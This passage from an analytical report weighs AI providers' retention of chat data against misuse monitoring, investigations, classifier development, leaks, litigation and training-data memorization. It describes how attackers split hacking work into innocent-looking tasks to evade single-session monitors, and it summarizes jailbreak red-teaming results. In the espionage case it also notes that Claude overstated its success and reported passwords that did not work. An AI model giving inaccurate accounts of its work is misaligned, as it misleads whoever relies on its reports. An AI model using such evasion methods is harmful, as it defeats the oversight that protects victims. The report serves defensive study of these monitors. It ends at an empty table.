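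As with classifier scores, though, the provider would struggle to check a flag without the text. A reviewer who sees only a 1 under "login form" cannot tell whether the user was copying a bank's website or doing homework for a class.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Misuse made up half of the test set, or close to it, but it is surely a tiny share of real use. Suppose that 100 of a service's million users are misusing it. If $p$ is the share of misusers, $R$ the detector's recall and $f$ the share of harmless users it flags, its precision is

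$$P = \frac{Rp}{Rp + f(1-p)}$$

From the counts above, $f$ is about 1.8 percent for the single-session detector (3 of 168) and 3.6 percent for Magnet (6 of 168). With $p$ at one in 10,000, the results are:

| | One session at a time | Magnet |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers found, of 100 | 45 | 75 |
| Harmless users flagged | about 18,000 | about 36,000 |
| Precision | 0.25% | 0.21% |

Magnet finds 30 more misusers than the single-session detector but also flags about 18,000 more harmless people, or roughly 600 for each extra misuser. Its F1 falls from 84 percent to about 0.4 percent, slightly below the single-session detector's 0.5 percent. Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 because it depends heavily on how common misuse is in the test set.

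A high AUC can be just as misleading when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines a different problem, agents that an outsider has taken over, but the same calculation applies. One detector had an AUC of 0.879, slightly better than the best result for the buffer of suspicious requests. When 2 percent of runs contained attacks, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. If only 0.1 percent did, 0.4 percent of its alerts would be correct.

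The estimate of 36,000 false flags is very rough. It assumes that real users resemble the harmless scenarios in Isak and Dressman's test, which mixed ordinary ChatGPT conversations with failed attack attempts. Failed attacks may set off a detector more often than ordinary use does. The detector with an AUC of 0.879, for instance, flagged 11.8 percent of ordinary runs and 21.8 percent of failed attacks. Magnet's false-flag rate for ordinary users could therefore be lower than 3.6 percent. The apparent doubling of false flags also rests on three scenarios, so Magnet's rate may be no higher than the single-session detector's.

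For half of its flags to be correct, a detector with Magnet's recall could flag only about one harmless user in 13,000. A test with 168 harmless scenarios is much too small to show that a detector meets this limit. Even if it flagged none of them, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 1.8 percent. Developers would need about 40,000 harmless cases with no false flags to be reasonably confident that it met the limit. Stored production traffic is the obvious source of that many realistic cases, though someone would still have to confirm that they were harmless.

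Providers can also check flagged users a second time before acting. Suppose a more careful check confirms 90 percent of the real misusers and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the harmless users. Magnet's flags would shrink to about 68 misusers and 360 harmless people, which staff could realistically review, and precision would rise to about 16 percent. But this assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and both might well flag a developer whose work looks like phishing.

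### Linking requests to a person

A system that monitors user histories must identify which requests come from the same person, but an account is only a rough guide. A business may send requests from thousands of its own customers through one API account. Those customers could easily obtain every component of an attack between them, even if none obtained more than one, and the system would then flag a harmless business.

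The opposite problem arises when one person uses several accounts. Isak and Dressman assume that attackers will stay on one account, and suggest that future systems could link accounts through payment details, devices or internet addresses. Brown and colleagues suggest stricter identity checks, and point out that opening many accounts costs an attacker money and may look unusual. Any of these measures would require providers to collect or use more information about ordinary customers.

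In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tried to connect requests by their content instead. Like Clio, their system groups similar text, but it does so as requests arrive. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a model reads the most suspicious ones together, whichever accounts they came from. The system added almost no delay to about 99 percent of requests.

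The researchers mixed simulated cyberattacks into harmless traffic and counted an attack as caught if the system refused any part of it. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 81 to 87 percent of attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.4 to 3.1 percent of harmless conversations. A standard monitor that saw one conversation at a time caught 75 percent, with a false-positive rate of 2.7 percent.

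With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 66 percent of attacks and the standard monitor caught 55 percent, both with a false-positive rate of about 1.5 percent. At that rate, a service would wrongly refuse something in about 15,000 of every million harmless conversations. The system's advantage narrowed as the harmless traffic grew, and harmful conversations are probably much rarer than one in 101 on a real service.

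Looking across accounts also helped stop attacks earlier. In one comparison with 100 times as much harmless traffic, the system caught 85 percent of attacks with a false-positive rate of 4.3 percent. The standard monitor had a false-positive rate of 9 percent when it caught as many. During two months of testing by six people, the system also caught repeated jailbreak attempts, which it was not designed to do, because the testers reused similar prompts in different sessions.

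All these results come from simulated attacks, and they cover few kinds of harm. Isak and Dressman studied phishing and a homemade incendiary device, the 2025 buffer experiments mostly used questions about biology, and the later system was tested on cybersecurity exercises. An expert checklist can only find attacks that experts have already broken into components. Real attackers also divide their work, as in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, but they may be more careful than the simulated ones or much less careful.

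### What a longer history changes

A monitor can only connect requests if it has a record of all of them at the same time. Almost any retention period is long enough to cover a project that takes a weekend, but Anthropic's 30-day period is too short for one that takes several months. The provider might still catch part of a long project if that part is suspicious enough on its own.

Keeping records derived from the text can extend the period over which sessions can be linked. A provider could delete the text after 30 days and keep a vector like Magnet's for a year, much as Anthropic already keeps classifier scores for longer than the text they describe. The monitor could then connect a new session with one from ten months earlier, but a reviewer could read only the new one.

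When investigators discover a new kind of misuse, stored text also lets them search the past 30 days for other people doing the same thing.

A longer history can also produce more false positives, particularly if entries are never removed, as in Magnet's record. Suppose an attack has four components and the detector flags anyone whose record contains at least two. Suppose also that each harmless session has a one-in-1,000 chance of adding any given component to the user's record, either by mistake or because the user had an innocent reason to ask for it. If the components appear independently, the detector flags 0.5 percent of harmless users after 30 sessions and 28 percent after 300. A provider could raise the threshold for users with long histories, but the detector would then miss more misusers. The provider could instead let old entries expire, but that would again limit how far back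 the monitor's record goes.

In early tests, the cross-account system kept ambiguous requests in memory for too long, which caused many false positives. The researchers responded by removing duplicates and showing the judge only the most suspicious requests in each group.

The best retention period also depends on how heavily people use the service. Someone who chats twice a week produces fewer than ten sessions in 30 days, while a company's agents may produce thousands. The published experiments measure histories in requests or sessions rather than days, so they offer little guidance on whether to keep data for 10, 30 or 90 days. To choose well, a provider would need to know how long real misuse projects last, which it can learn only by investigating them.

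## Investigating misuse and improving safeguards from it

When a monitor flags an account, an investigator has to work out whether the flag is right, what else the people behind the account have done, and whom they have harmed. In the cases providers have published, stored records seem to have helped most in working out how many accounts an operation used and how many victims it had. Providers also use what they learn to improve their safety classifiers. They can build much of a classifier from invented examples and simulated attacks, but they need ordinary traffic to measure how often it blocks harmless requests.

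### From a lead to a new detection rule

An investigation often begins with an automated flag, but it can also begin with an outside tip. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, which Anthropic first identified after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner. Outside researchers usually know the name of an organization or website rather than an account, so the provider needs records it can search for a match.

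Investigators then read the account's history and search for similar accounts, such as those that share a payment card or repeat the same unusual instructions. They can search only the text that the provider still has. Anthropic exempts conversations under a safety investigation from the 30-day deletion schedule for its most capable models, so opening a case preserves the remaining conversations but cannot recover any that the company has already deleted.

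Some of the evidence that connects the parts of an operation is outside the provider's records. Another operation in the September 2026 report ran about 70 news websites that looked independent. Investigators connected them to a single Claude account because the sites shared hosting, and traced the account to a French advertising agency.

Accounts can also mislead investigators. Several groups of hackers used stolen API keys, the credentials a customer's software uses to call a model, so their requests appeared under the names of innocent companies. One campaign against European political parties and media outlets ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. An investigator with only the billing records could easily have blamed the customers whose keys were stolen.

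Once investigators know enough, the provider bans the accounts, warns victims or the police where appropriate, and writes a rule to catch similar behaviour. In the Central African case, Anthropic removed the account and then built automated detections based on the operation's behaviour. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of January 1, 2027 for a system that can investigate with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. When a customer uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its own security team receives the alerts and investigates, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*.

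### Two hacking campaigns

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The attackers' software split the work into tasks that each looked legitimate on its own, and Anthropic detected the attack only after it had gone on for some time. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified the authorities and some of the affected organizations.

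Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. Much of the evidence for this is metadata. At its peak the operation sent several requests per second, faster than any person could type them. It also sent Claude far more text than Claude wrote back, which suggests that Claude was reading stolen data rather than writing explanations. A provider would have these timings and lengths even under zero data retention. But Anthropic could not have used them to work out which organizations to warn. Its investigators almost certainly needed the text for that.

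Claude often overstated its success to the attackers and sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work. Investigators had to validate the break-ins Claude reported, because simply counting them would have produced too high a total.

A later group, probably based in Changsha, China, targeted about 50 organizations. According to Anthropic, the group took student data from an education company, gained access to a retailer's systems and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. A lead agent assigned tasks to many other agents. The group saved its target lists and stolen passwords so that a new session could continue where the last one had stopped, and a monitor that checked only one session would have missed most of this activity.

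Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates and found that one was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. It does not explain how it learned this, but people often mention such details when they ask a chatbot for help. The company banned the accounts and added monitoring for related activity. The case supports keeping records across sessions, but Anthropic has not published what first exposed the group or how far back its investigators had to search, so it is unclear from this case how long records should be kept.

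### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Developers often train a small model on a larger model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic forbids competitors from distilling Claude without permission and does not offer Claude in China. It reports that operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, nevertheless collected over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026, in the largest such campaign it had measured.

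At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than 860 a day per account, which would be unremarkable for a business using the API. The accounts would have stood out much more when someone compared them with each other, partly because Alibaba's software added the same instruction to every request.

Anthropic uses metadata and content to find such networks. It looks for irregular patterns across accounts and uses classifiers trained to recognize attempts to extract a model's abilities. It also tries to identify the organization behind a network instead of banning accounts one by one, because the organization can switch to other accounts. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in that pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi,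 two other Chinese developers, so an account correctly linked to Alibaba was not always used by Alibaba alone.

The investigations also led to changes in Claude. For example, it now summarizes its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. However, detection was not quick, since one campaign collected 151 million exchanges over three months. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot check its attributions without the underlying records.

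### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had concluded that it broke the rules on use. OpenAI's staff considered telling the police, as CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports, but did not see the credible and imminent planning that the company then required for a referral.

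In this case OpenAI had the records and read them, so longer retention would probably not have changed the decision. The main problem was the threshold for going to the police. OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria, because a user may be dangerous without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would have referred the account under the new criteria. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting.

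OpenAI also failed to connect the attacker's two accounts until the attacker's name became public, even though it has a system for spotting banned users who come back. It then reported the second account to the police. Searching past data is much easier once investigators have a name, but here they got it too late to prevent the attack.

In March, the minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether the police should see it (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). A provider can apply a new threshold to old cases only if it has kept the flagged text, as providers often do. Searching for people the old classifiers missed would also require the unflagged conversations.

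The stored chats may also let outsiders judge OpenAI's decision. The company refused to share them with the government of British Columbia, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). It is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce related documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). But on December 3, 2026, in lawsuits brought by the province, survivors and victims' families, a federal judge in California ordered that the chats be made public with narrow redactions. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the redactions cover material such as advice on making weapons.

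### Cases that nobody sees

Outsiders rarely see such records. Providers normally choose which cases to publish and write the accounts themselves, and Anthropic describes the cases in its September 2026 report as the most notable and novel rather than typical misuse. An operation that a provider never noticed cannot appear in its reports, so readers can't estimate what share of misuse the provider detects, even from a long list of successes. The public learned of the second Tumbler Ridge account only because its owner committed a crime too serious to overlook.

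Providers also see only the part of an operation that passes through their own models. One of OpenAI's threat reports describes a cluster of linked accounts, one of which had been debugging code for a tool to monitor social media. OpenAI could not see whether anyone had used the code. When Anthropic investigated influence operations, it had to rely on public reporting and data from other platforms to learn what happened to the content after Claude produced it.

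A larger set of cases can at least show what detected misusers have in common. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most dangerous users stood out more for how they coordinated the AI's work than for their technical skill, and Anthropic updated its classifiers to detect this coordination. The sample contains only people Anthropic caught, so if its detectors were already good at detecting coordinated agents, such users would be overrepresented.

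### Turning one attack into a better classifier

When investigators find a new jailbreak, the provider wants to block other versions of it as well as the exact text. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested a way to do this from very few examples. They started with one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak, and had a language model write 1,000 variants of each kind, in the same style but with different harmful requests. They then retrained a safety classifier on these variants and on harmless prompts from WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Finally, they adjusted the score at which the classifier blocks a prompt, so that it would block about as many harmless prompts as before.

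Averaged over three chat models, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by 99.6 percent. It cut the success rate by 93.6 percent when the researchers altered each kind of jailbreak in ways not included in the training data. Across both groups of attacks, the success rate was about 12 percent when the researchers trained the classifier on repeated copies of the original examples, and 1.3 percent when they trained it on the full set of variants.

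Peng and colleagues assumed that the provider can recognize a successful jailbreak after the model has answered, with a check that is too slow or expensive to run on live conversations. This reasonably describes an investigation, but the provider has to keep the exchange until the check has run. A bug bounty, in which a company pays people to report successful attacks, can also supply the first example. Rapid response is much less useful if a single answer can cause a disaster, because the provider can respond only after an attack has succeeded. Anthropic's May 2025 plan for safeguarding more capable models therefore combined rapid response with real-time classifiers and other measures.

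A provider can also train a classifier before any attack has occurred. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) started from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, called a constitution. A model generated training examples from the list, and the researchers added large pools of harmless text. When a new threat appears, the developer can change the list and generate new examples.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, improved on this design. Their final system watches for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in two stages. The first stage is a probe, a small calculation on numbers that the main model produces anyway while it writes, so checking every exchange costs almost nothing. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

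$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

It refuses the request if $z$ is too high. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of real traffic to the second stage. Combining the two worked better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes.

Anthropic tested this system and three earlier designs by having people try to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as high-risk if it worked on more than five of them.

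| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then a better one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

In an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts to break the final system, nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions. The system also added only about one fortieth as much computation as the second design. But the evidence that it is harder to break is limited. Participants found one high-risk attack in 198,000 attempts, whereas the first design's failure rate would have produced about four, so the difference could be luck. For the third design, expert testers outside the bounty programme found methods that worked on every question,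 even though the bounty participants had not.

### Finding attacks without users

Paid testers carried out the attacks in these tests, and software may now be able to replace many of these testers. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built an automated system for red-teaming, which means attacking one's own defences to find their weaknesses. It compared this system with the bug bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. In 24 comparisons, covering eight questions for each of three generations of classifiers, the automated system beat the best human submission 23 times and tied once. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

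This weakens one argument for keeping user data. If a provider can find most jailbreaks itself within two days, it has less need to wait for a customer to reveal one. It can also use the attacks in the kind of retraining that Peng and colleagues tested, without reading anyone's conversations.

The 24 comparisons are not independent, since they reuse the same eight questions on related classifiers, and they cover only one kind of harm. Anthropic had also not yet published its methods in detail. More importantly, Anthropic compared software with paid volunteers, whose attacks are not user data either. A more informative test would measure how many of the jailbreaks found in real traffic the automated system had already discovered.

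Automated red-teaming also cannot replace investigators. It may show that a classifier has a weakness, but not that a particular group has exploited that weakness to attack a hospital. And when misuse consists of ordinary-looking requests, as much of the hacking in Anthropic's cases did, there may be no jailbreak to find.

### How often a classifier blocks the innocent

Testing a classifier with attacks can reveal what it misses, but not how many harmless requests it blocks. A classifier that blocked everything would pass any red-teaming exercise. To measure false positives, a developer needs harmless requests in roughly the proportions in which people make them.

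Cunningham and colleagues measured this by running their final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. This was a shadow deployment, meaning that the system scored live requests but did not act on the scores. It would have refused 0.05 percent of them. The researchers compare this with 0.38 percent for the original system from 2025, but their own version of that older design refused only 0.073 percent. The reduction in refusals from the older design may therefore be closer to a third than to the 87 percent the first comparison suggests.

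Some of those flags are correct, so when misuse is very rare, the share of traffic flagged is practically an upper limit on the false-positive rate. The final system therefore wrongly refuses at most about one harmless request in 2,000. On a service with 100 million requests a day, that could still mean up to 50,000 wrong refusals.

Public conversations are a poor substitute for this measurement. The researchers had tuned the first two designs in the table so that each refused 0.1 percent of WildChat prompts. On real traffic both refused less than that, and the first refused almost twice as many requests as the second. A developer with only WildChat would have thought them equally disruptive. (Anthropic may have measured them on traffic from different periods, which could account for part of the gap.)

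The measurement also requires a lot of traffic. With 10,000 requests, the two designs would produce about seven and four refusals, too few to tell the designs apart. With 100,000, they would produce about 73 and 38, a clear difference.

A provider can count flags without storing text, but it needs the text to check whether they are correct. Stored requests also let it run an old and a new classifier on the same traffic and read the cases where the two disagree, instead of waiting weeks for a new shadow deployment. Reducing false positives is one of Anthropic's stated purposes for its 30-day retention rule, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that training data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

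A classifier can be a serious nuisance to biologists while barely affecting the overall refusal rate, because few people in a general collection of chats ask about pathogens or toxins for their work. When the researchers set a probe and their other classifiers to refuse the same share of WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the others did. Many of the biologists who make such requests probably work for hospitals and drug companies, which are among the customers most likely to want their data deleted. If all of that data is deleted, the traffic that remains for testing will contain too few of the harmless requests that a classifier is most likely to get wrong.

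## What keeping the data costs in privacy, law and security

Hospitals and drug companies have reasons to want their conversations deleted. Outsiders can steal a stored conversation, staff can read it, and a court can order the provider to hand it over. If the provider trains on it, the model may later repeat parts of it. Deleting data quickly reduces these risks, but it also destroys evidence, and some laws require companies to keep records.

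### Leaks

Chat & Ask AI is a phone app that passes users' messages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It claims more than 50 million users and stores their chats in its own database, which was so badly configured that outsiders could easily get in. A security researcher gained access to about 300 million messages from more than 25 million people, according to Fox News' *Millions of AI chat messages exposed in app data leak*. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that some users had asked the app to write suicide notes.

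302.ai, a Hong Kong service that resells access to many companies' models, left 17.6 million files in a storage folder that anyone could open. The files included more than 144,000 chat logs, some with home addresses and birth dates, according to *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* by Cybernews, whose researchers found the folder. Cybernews has no evidence that criminals copied the files.

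Both leaks came from companies between the user and the model, which a model provider's zero-retention promise does not cover.

An intruder can copy whatever is in the store on the first day and whatever arrives until someone closes the gap. If a service receives $m$ messages a day, deletes them after $T$ days and takes $D$ days to close the gap, the number exposed is about

$$m\,(T + D)$$

TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* reports that the 302.ai folder stayed open for about a month after Cybernews found it. With $D$ at 30 days, a service that deletes messages after 30 days would expose 60 days of them, and one that deletes after five years would expose about 31 times as many. Cutting retention from 30 days to 7 would still expose 37 days of messages, so a provider that already deletes after 30 days may gain more from noticing intruders sooner than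 from shortening retention further.

Encryption helps if an intruder gets the files without the keys, as could have happened with 302.ai. It would probably have done little to protect the messages in Chat & Ask AI, because the database accepted outsiders as legitimate users and would have decrypted the messages for them.

Customers also struggle to check whether a provider deletes what it promised to delete. The security company Dragos tested this by sending about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained its own fake login keys for an empty Amazon cloud account, so if anyone tried a key, Dragos could tell which prompt they had read. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that at least three providers showed signs of leaking data. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies that run models, removed three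 providers from its service in November 2026. It also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model) until they pass new tests.

If somebody uses a fake key included in a prompt, that is strong evidence that somebody read the prompt. But a company could store the prompt for years without anyone trying the key, so an unused key is only weak evidence that the prompt was deleted.

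Users also expose chats themselves, often without realizing it. In July 2026, hundreds of Claude conversations appeared in Google's search results, some containing medical records or the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. The users had clicked "Share", which creates a public web page, and Anthropic had not added the usual tag for excluding such pages from search results, according to Newsbricks' *Claude AI Chats Appear on Google Search; Anthropic Responds* (2026). Anthropic said that nobody had broken into its systems and that the users had chosen to publish the chats.

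That is true, but the button warned only that anyone with the link could see the chat and did not mention search engines, according to Mediafax's *Sute de conversații ale utilizatorilor cu Claude AI au fost scurse*, which cites the BBC. Anthropic soon blocked the search engines, but people had already saved and spread many of the chats. OpenAI had a similar problem a year earlier, and a researcher later collected about 100,000 shared ChatGPT conversations, according to Dagens PS's *Delade AI-samtal dyker upp i sökmotorer*.

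### Staff, police and new purposes

One well-documented case of staff abuse involves home cameras rather than chatbots. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that an employee of Ring, Amazon's camera company, had watched thousands of recordings of women in their bedrooms and bathrooms. The employee stopped only when a colleague noticed. Ring could not determine how many others had done the same, because it had not monitored who opened the videos.

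With an access log like the one Anthropic keeps for its most capable models, a company could find out afterwards who had looked at user data. The log prevents abuse only if staff know that someone checks it.

The FTC also alleged that Ring had used customers' videos to train its algorithms without their consent. Any company that holds data can find a new use for it. When Anthropic began training on consumer chats by default in 2025, it limited the change to new chats and old ones that users resumed.

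Providers can make such changes harder by keeping safety records in a separate store that their training teams cannot open. The separation is rarely complete, because providers also train safety classifiers on flagged text. But a classifier normally returns a score rather than text, so it is much less likely than a chatbot to repeat someone's words.

Police can also ask for stored chats. In October 2025, Forbes reported on what it called the first known US warrant requiring OpenAI to identify a user from prompts. A suspect in a child-abuse investigation had told an undercover agent about two harmless prompts, and investigators wanted to know whose account they came from. Forbes also reported that OpenAI had given governments information from 132 accounts in the second half of 2024, which is very few for a service of its size.

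A provider can't hand over text that it has deleted, which protects both innocent users and criminals. Under US law, investigators seeking a warrant can require a provider to preserve an account's existing records for 90 days, and they can renew the request once.

### The New York Times lawsuit

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to build ChatGPT, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to check how often it reproduced their articles. OpenAI was still deleting chats on its normal schedule.

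On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI could no longer keep its promise to erase deleted chats within 30 days for users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, or for API customers without a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says the order did not affect customers with such an agreement, because OpenAI had stored nothing to preserve. The court also exempted ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large companies.

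OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025, after about four and a half months. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of websites identified by the publishers.

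OpenAI says the remaining data dates from April to September 2025. It presumably starts in April because the company still had chats that users had deleted up to 30 days before the order. Only a small legal and security team can open this data, and only to meet legal obligations. That limits the harm, but someone who deleted a chat that summer had good reason to think it would be gone within a month.

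The publishers also wanted to read chats. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers later asked for 120 million but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. These were a random sample of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

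In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected this, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026. Lee (2026) explains the reasoning in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*. Chats that do not reproduce an article may still show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with newspapers, which matters to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission.

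The judges accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy. Stein thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting the publishers' use of the data protected that interest well enough. He also distinguished the chats from wiretapped phone calls, because users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. OpenAI had argued in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that disclosure on this scale could not be proportionate.

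A random sample reaches many people who have nothing to do with a case. Suppose that it contains one chat in every 1,000. Someone with 500 chats in the period then has about a 39 percent chance that at least one of theirs is in it:

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{500} \approx 0.39$$

OpenAI handed over the sample in December 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions to remove identifying details, over a thousand per chat. Wang called the data "unusable", and in January OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions. In March 2026 she ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

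The two sides still disagree about what OpenAI deleted. In July 2026, the Times and the other publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI destroyed billions of chats after the Times sued and kept deleting them after the May 2025 order. They also say OpenAI had to replace more than a million of the 20 million sampled chats because it had deleted the originals.

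The newspaper groups also allege that OpenAI already had 78 million de-identified chats while it was telling the court how hard such a sample would be to prepare. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI as deception alleged* (Crane-Newman), a report for the New York Daily News, which is one of the plaintiffs. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the court in August that it had not violated the order.

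The court had not ruled on fair use by the start of November 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

Never storing the text protected privacy more completely than any other measure in this case. It would also have left the publishers with no logs to examine, and people who believe a chatbot has harmed them may need such logs as evidence.

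### When a model repeats its training data

A model can also disclose a chat by memorizing it in training and repeating it to someone else. Researchers measure this in two main ways. One is to plant a made-up secret in the training data, much as Dragos planted fake keys in prompts. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2019) defines the exposure of a planted secret $s$ as

$$\text{exposure}(s) = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}(s)$$

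Here $|R|$ is the number of secrets the researchers could have planted, and the rank is the planted secret's position when they sort all the possible secrets from most to least probable under the model. A random nine-digit number has a billion possibilities. If the model has learned nothing about the secret, the secret will typically rank near the middle, for an exposure of about 1. If the secret ranks first, the exposure is about 30.

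The other way is to give the model the words that came before a passage in its training data and see whether it reproduces the passage exactly. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues found that a model with 6 billion parameters had memorized at least 1 percent of its training data in this sense. Larger models memorized more. On a test set with many repeated passages, a tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages that a model could reproduce by about 19 percentage points.

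Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that when a passage appeared ten times in the training data, models generated it about 1,000 times as often as a passage that appeared once. Filters that drop near-identical prompts, like Meta's, therefore help with privacy too, but they can miss an email signature that someone pastes into hundreds of otherwise different prompts.

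Commercial products can leak training data as well. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages of its training data word for word, some of which included people's contact details (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*). They confirmed the passages by matching them to text from the web, so the experiment does not show whether ChatGPT could repeat its users' chats.

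The risk that a model memorizes users' chats depends on how the developer trains on them. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) compared training a model directly on examples with using them for reinforcement learning, including to train the reward model. Memorization was much less likely with reinforcement learning, probably because the model learns from scores on its own answers instead of copying the examples. Using a thumbs-up only to train a reward model is therefore safer than training the model to imitate the chat. However, examples the model had memorized earlier in training usually stayed memorized after reinforcement learning.

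Developers can remove names, numbers and addresses first, but a person may still be recognizable from the rest. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) found that a commercial tool for removing personal details failed to protect 74 percent of the information in a set of medical questions. OpenAI's 19 billion redactions show the opposite problem, where a tool removes so much that the text is no longer useful.

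Removing one person's details can expose someone else's. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025), Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues found that a model retrained without some personal details could memorize others that the original model had not repeated. A provider that retrains a model to honour a deletion request would therefore have to test it again, because the remaining users' details may be less safe than before.

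Differential privacy gives a firmer guarantee by adding noise during training, so that no single example can affect the model much. It usually makes the model worse, and the guarantee covers only the unit the developer chooses, such as a sentence. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) applied it to individual sentences, and their models still leaked about 3 percent of the personal details. One likely reason is that a name can appear in many sentences.

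### Duties to delete and duties to keep

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a purpose limitation rule, which requires a company to collect personal data for stated purposes and not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. Its storage limitation rule forbids keeping data in identifiable form for longer than those purposes require, but does not set a number of days for keeping chats. A provider can probably defend a 30-day abuse log if it can show that investigators need that long, but it would struggle to defend keeping everything in case a use turns up.

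Other laws apply to particular industries or kinds of content, and some of them require companies to keep records:

| Rule | Who it applies to | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
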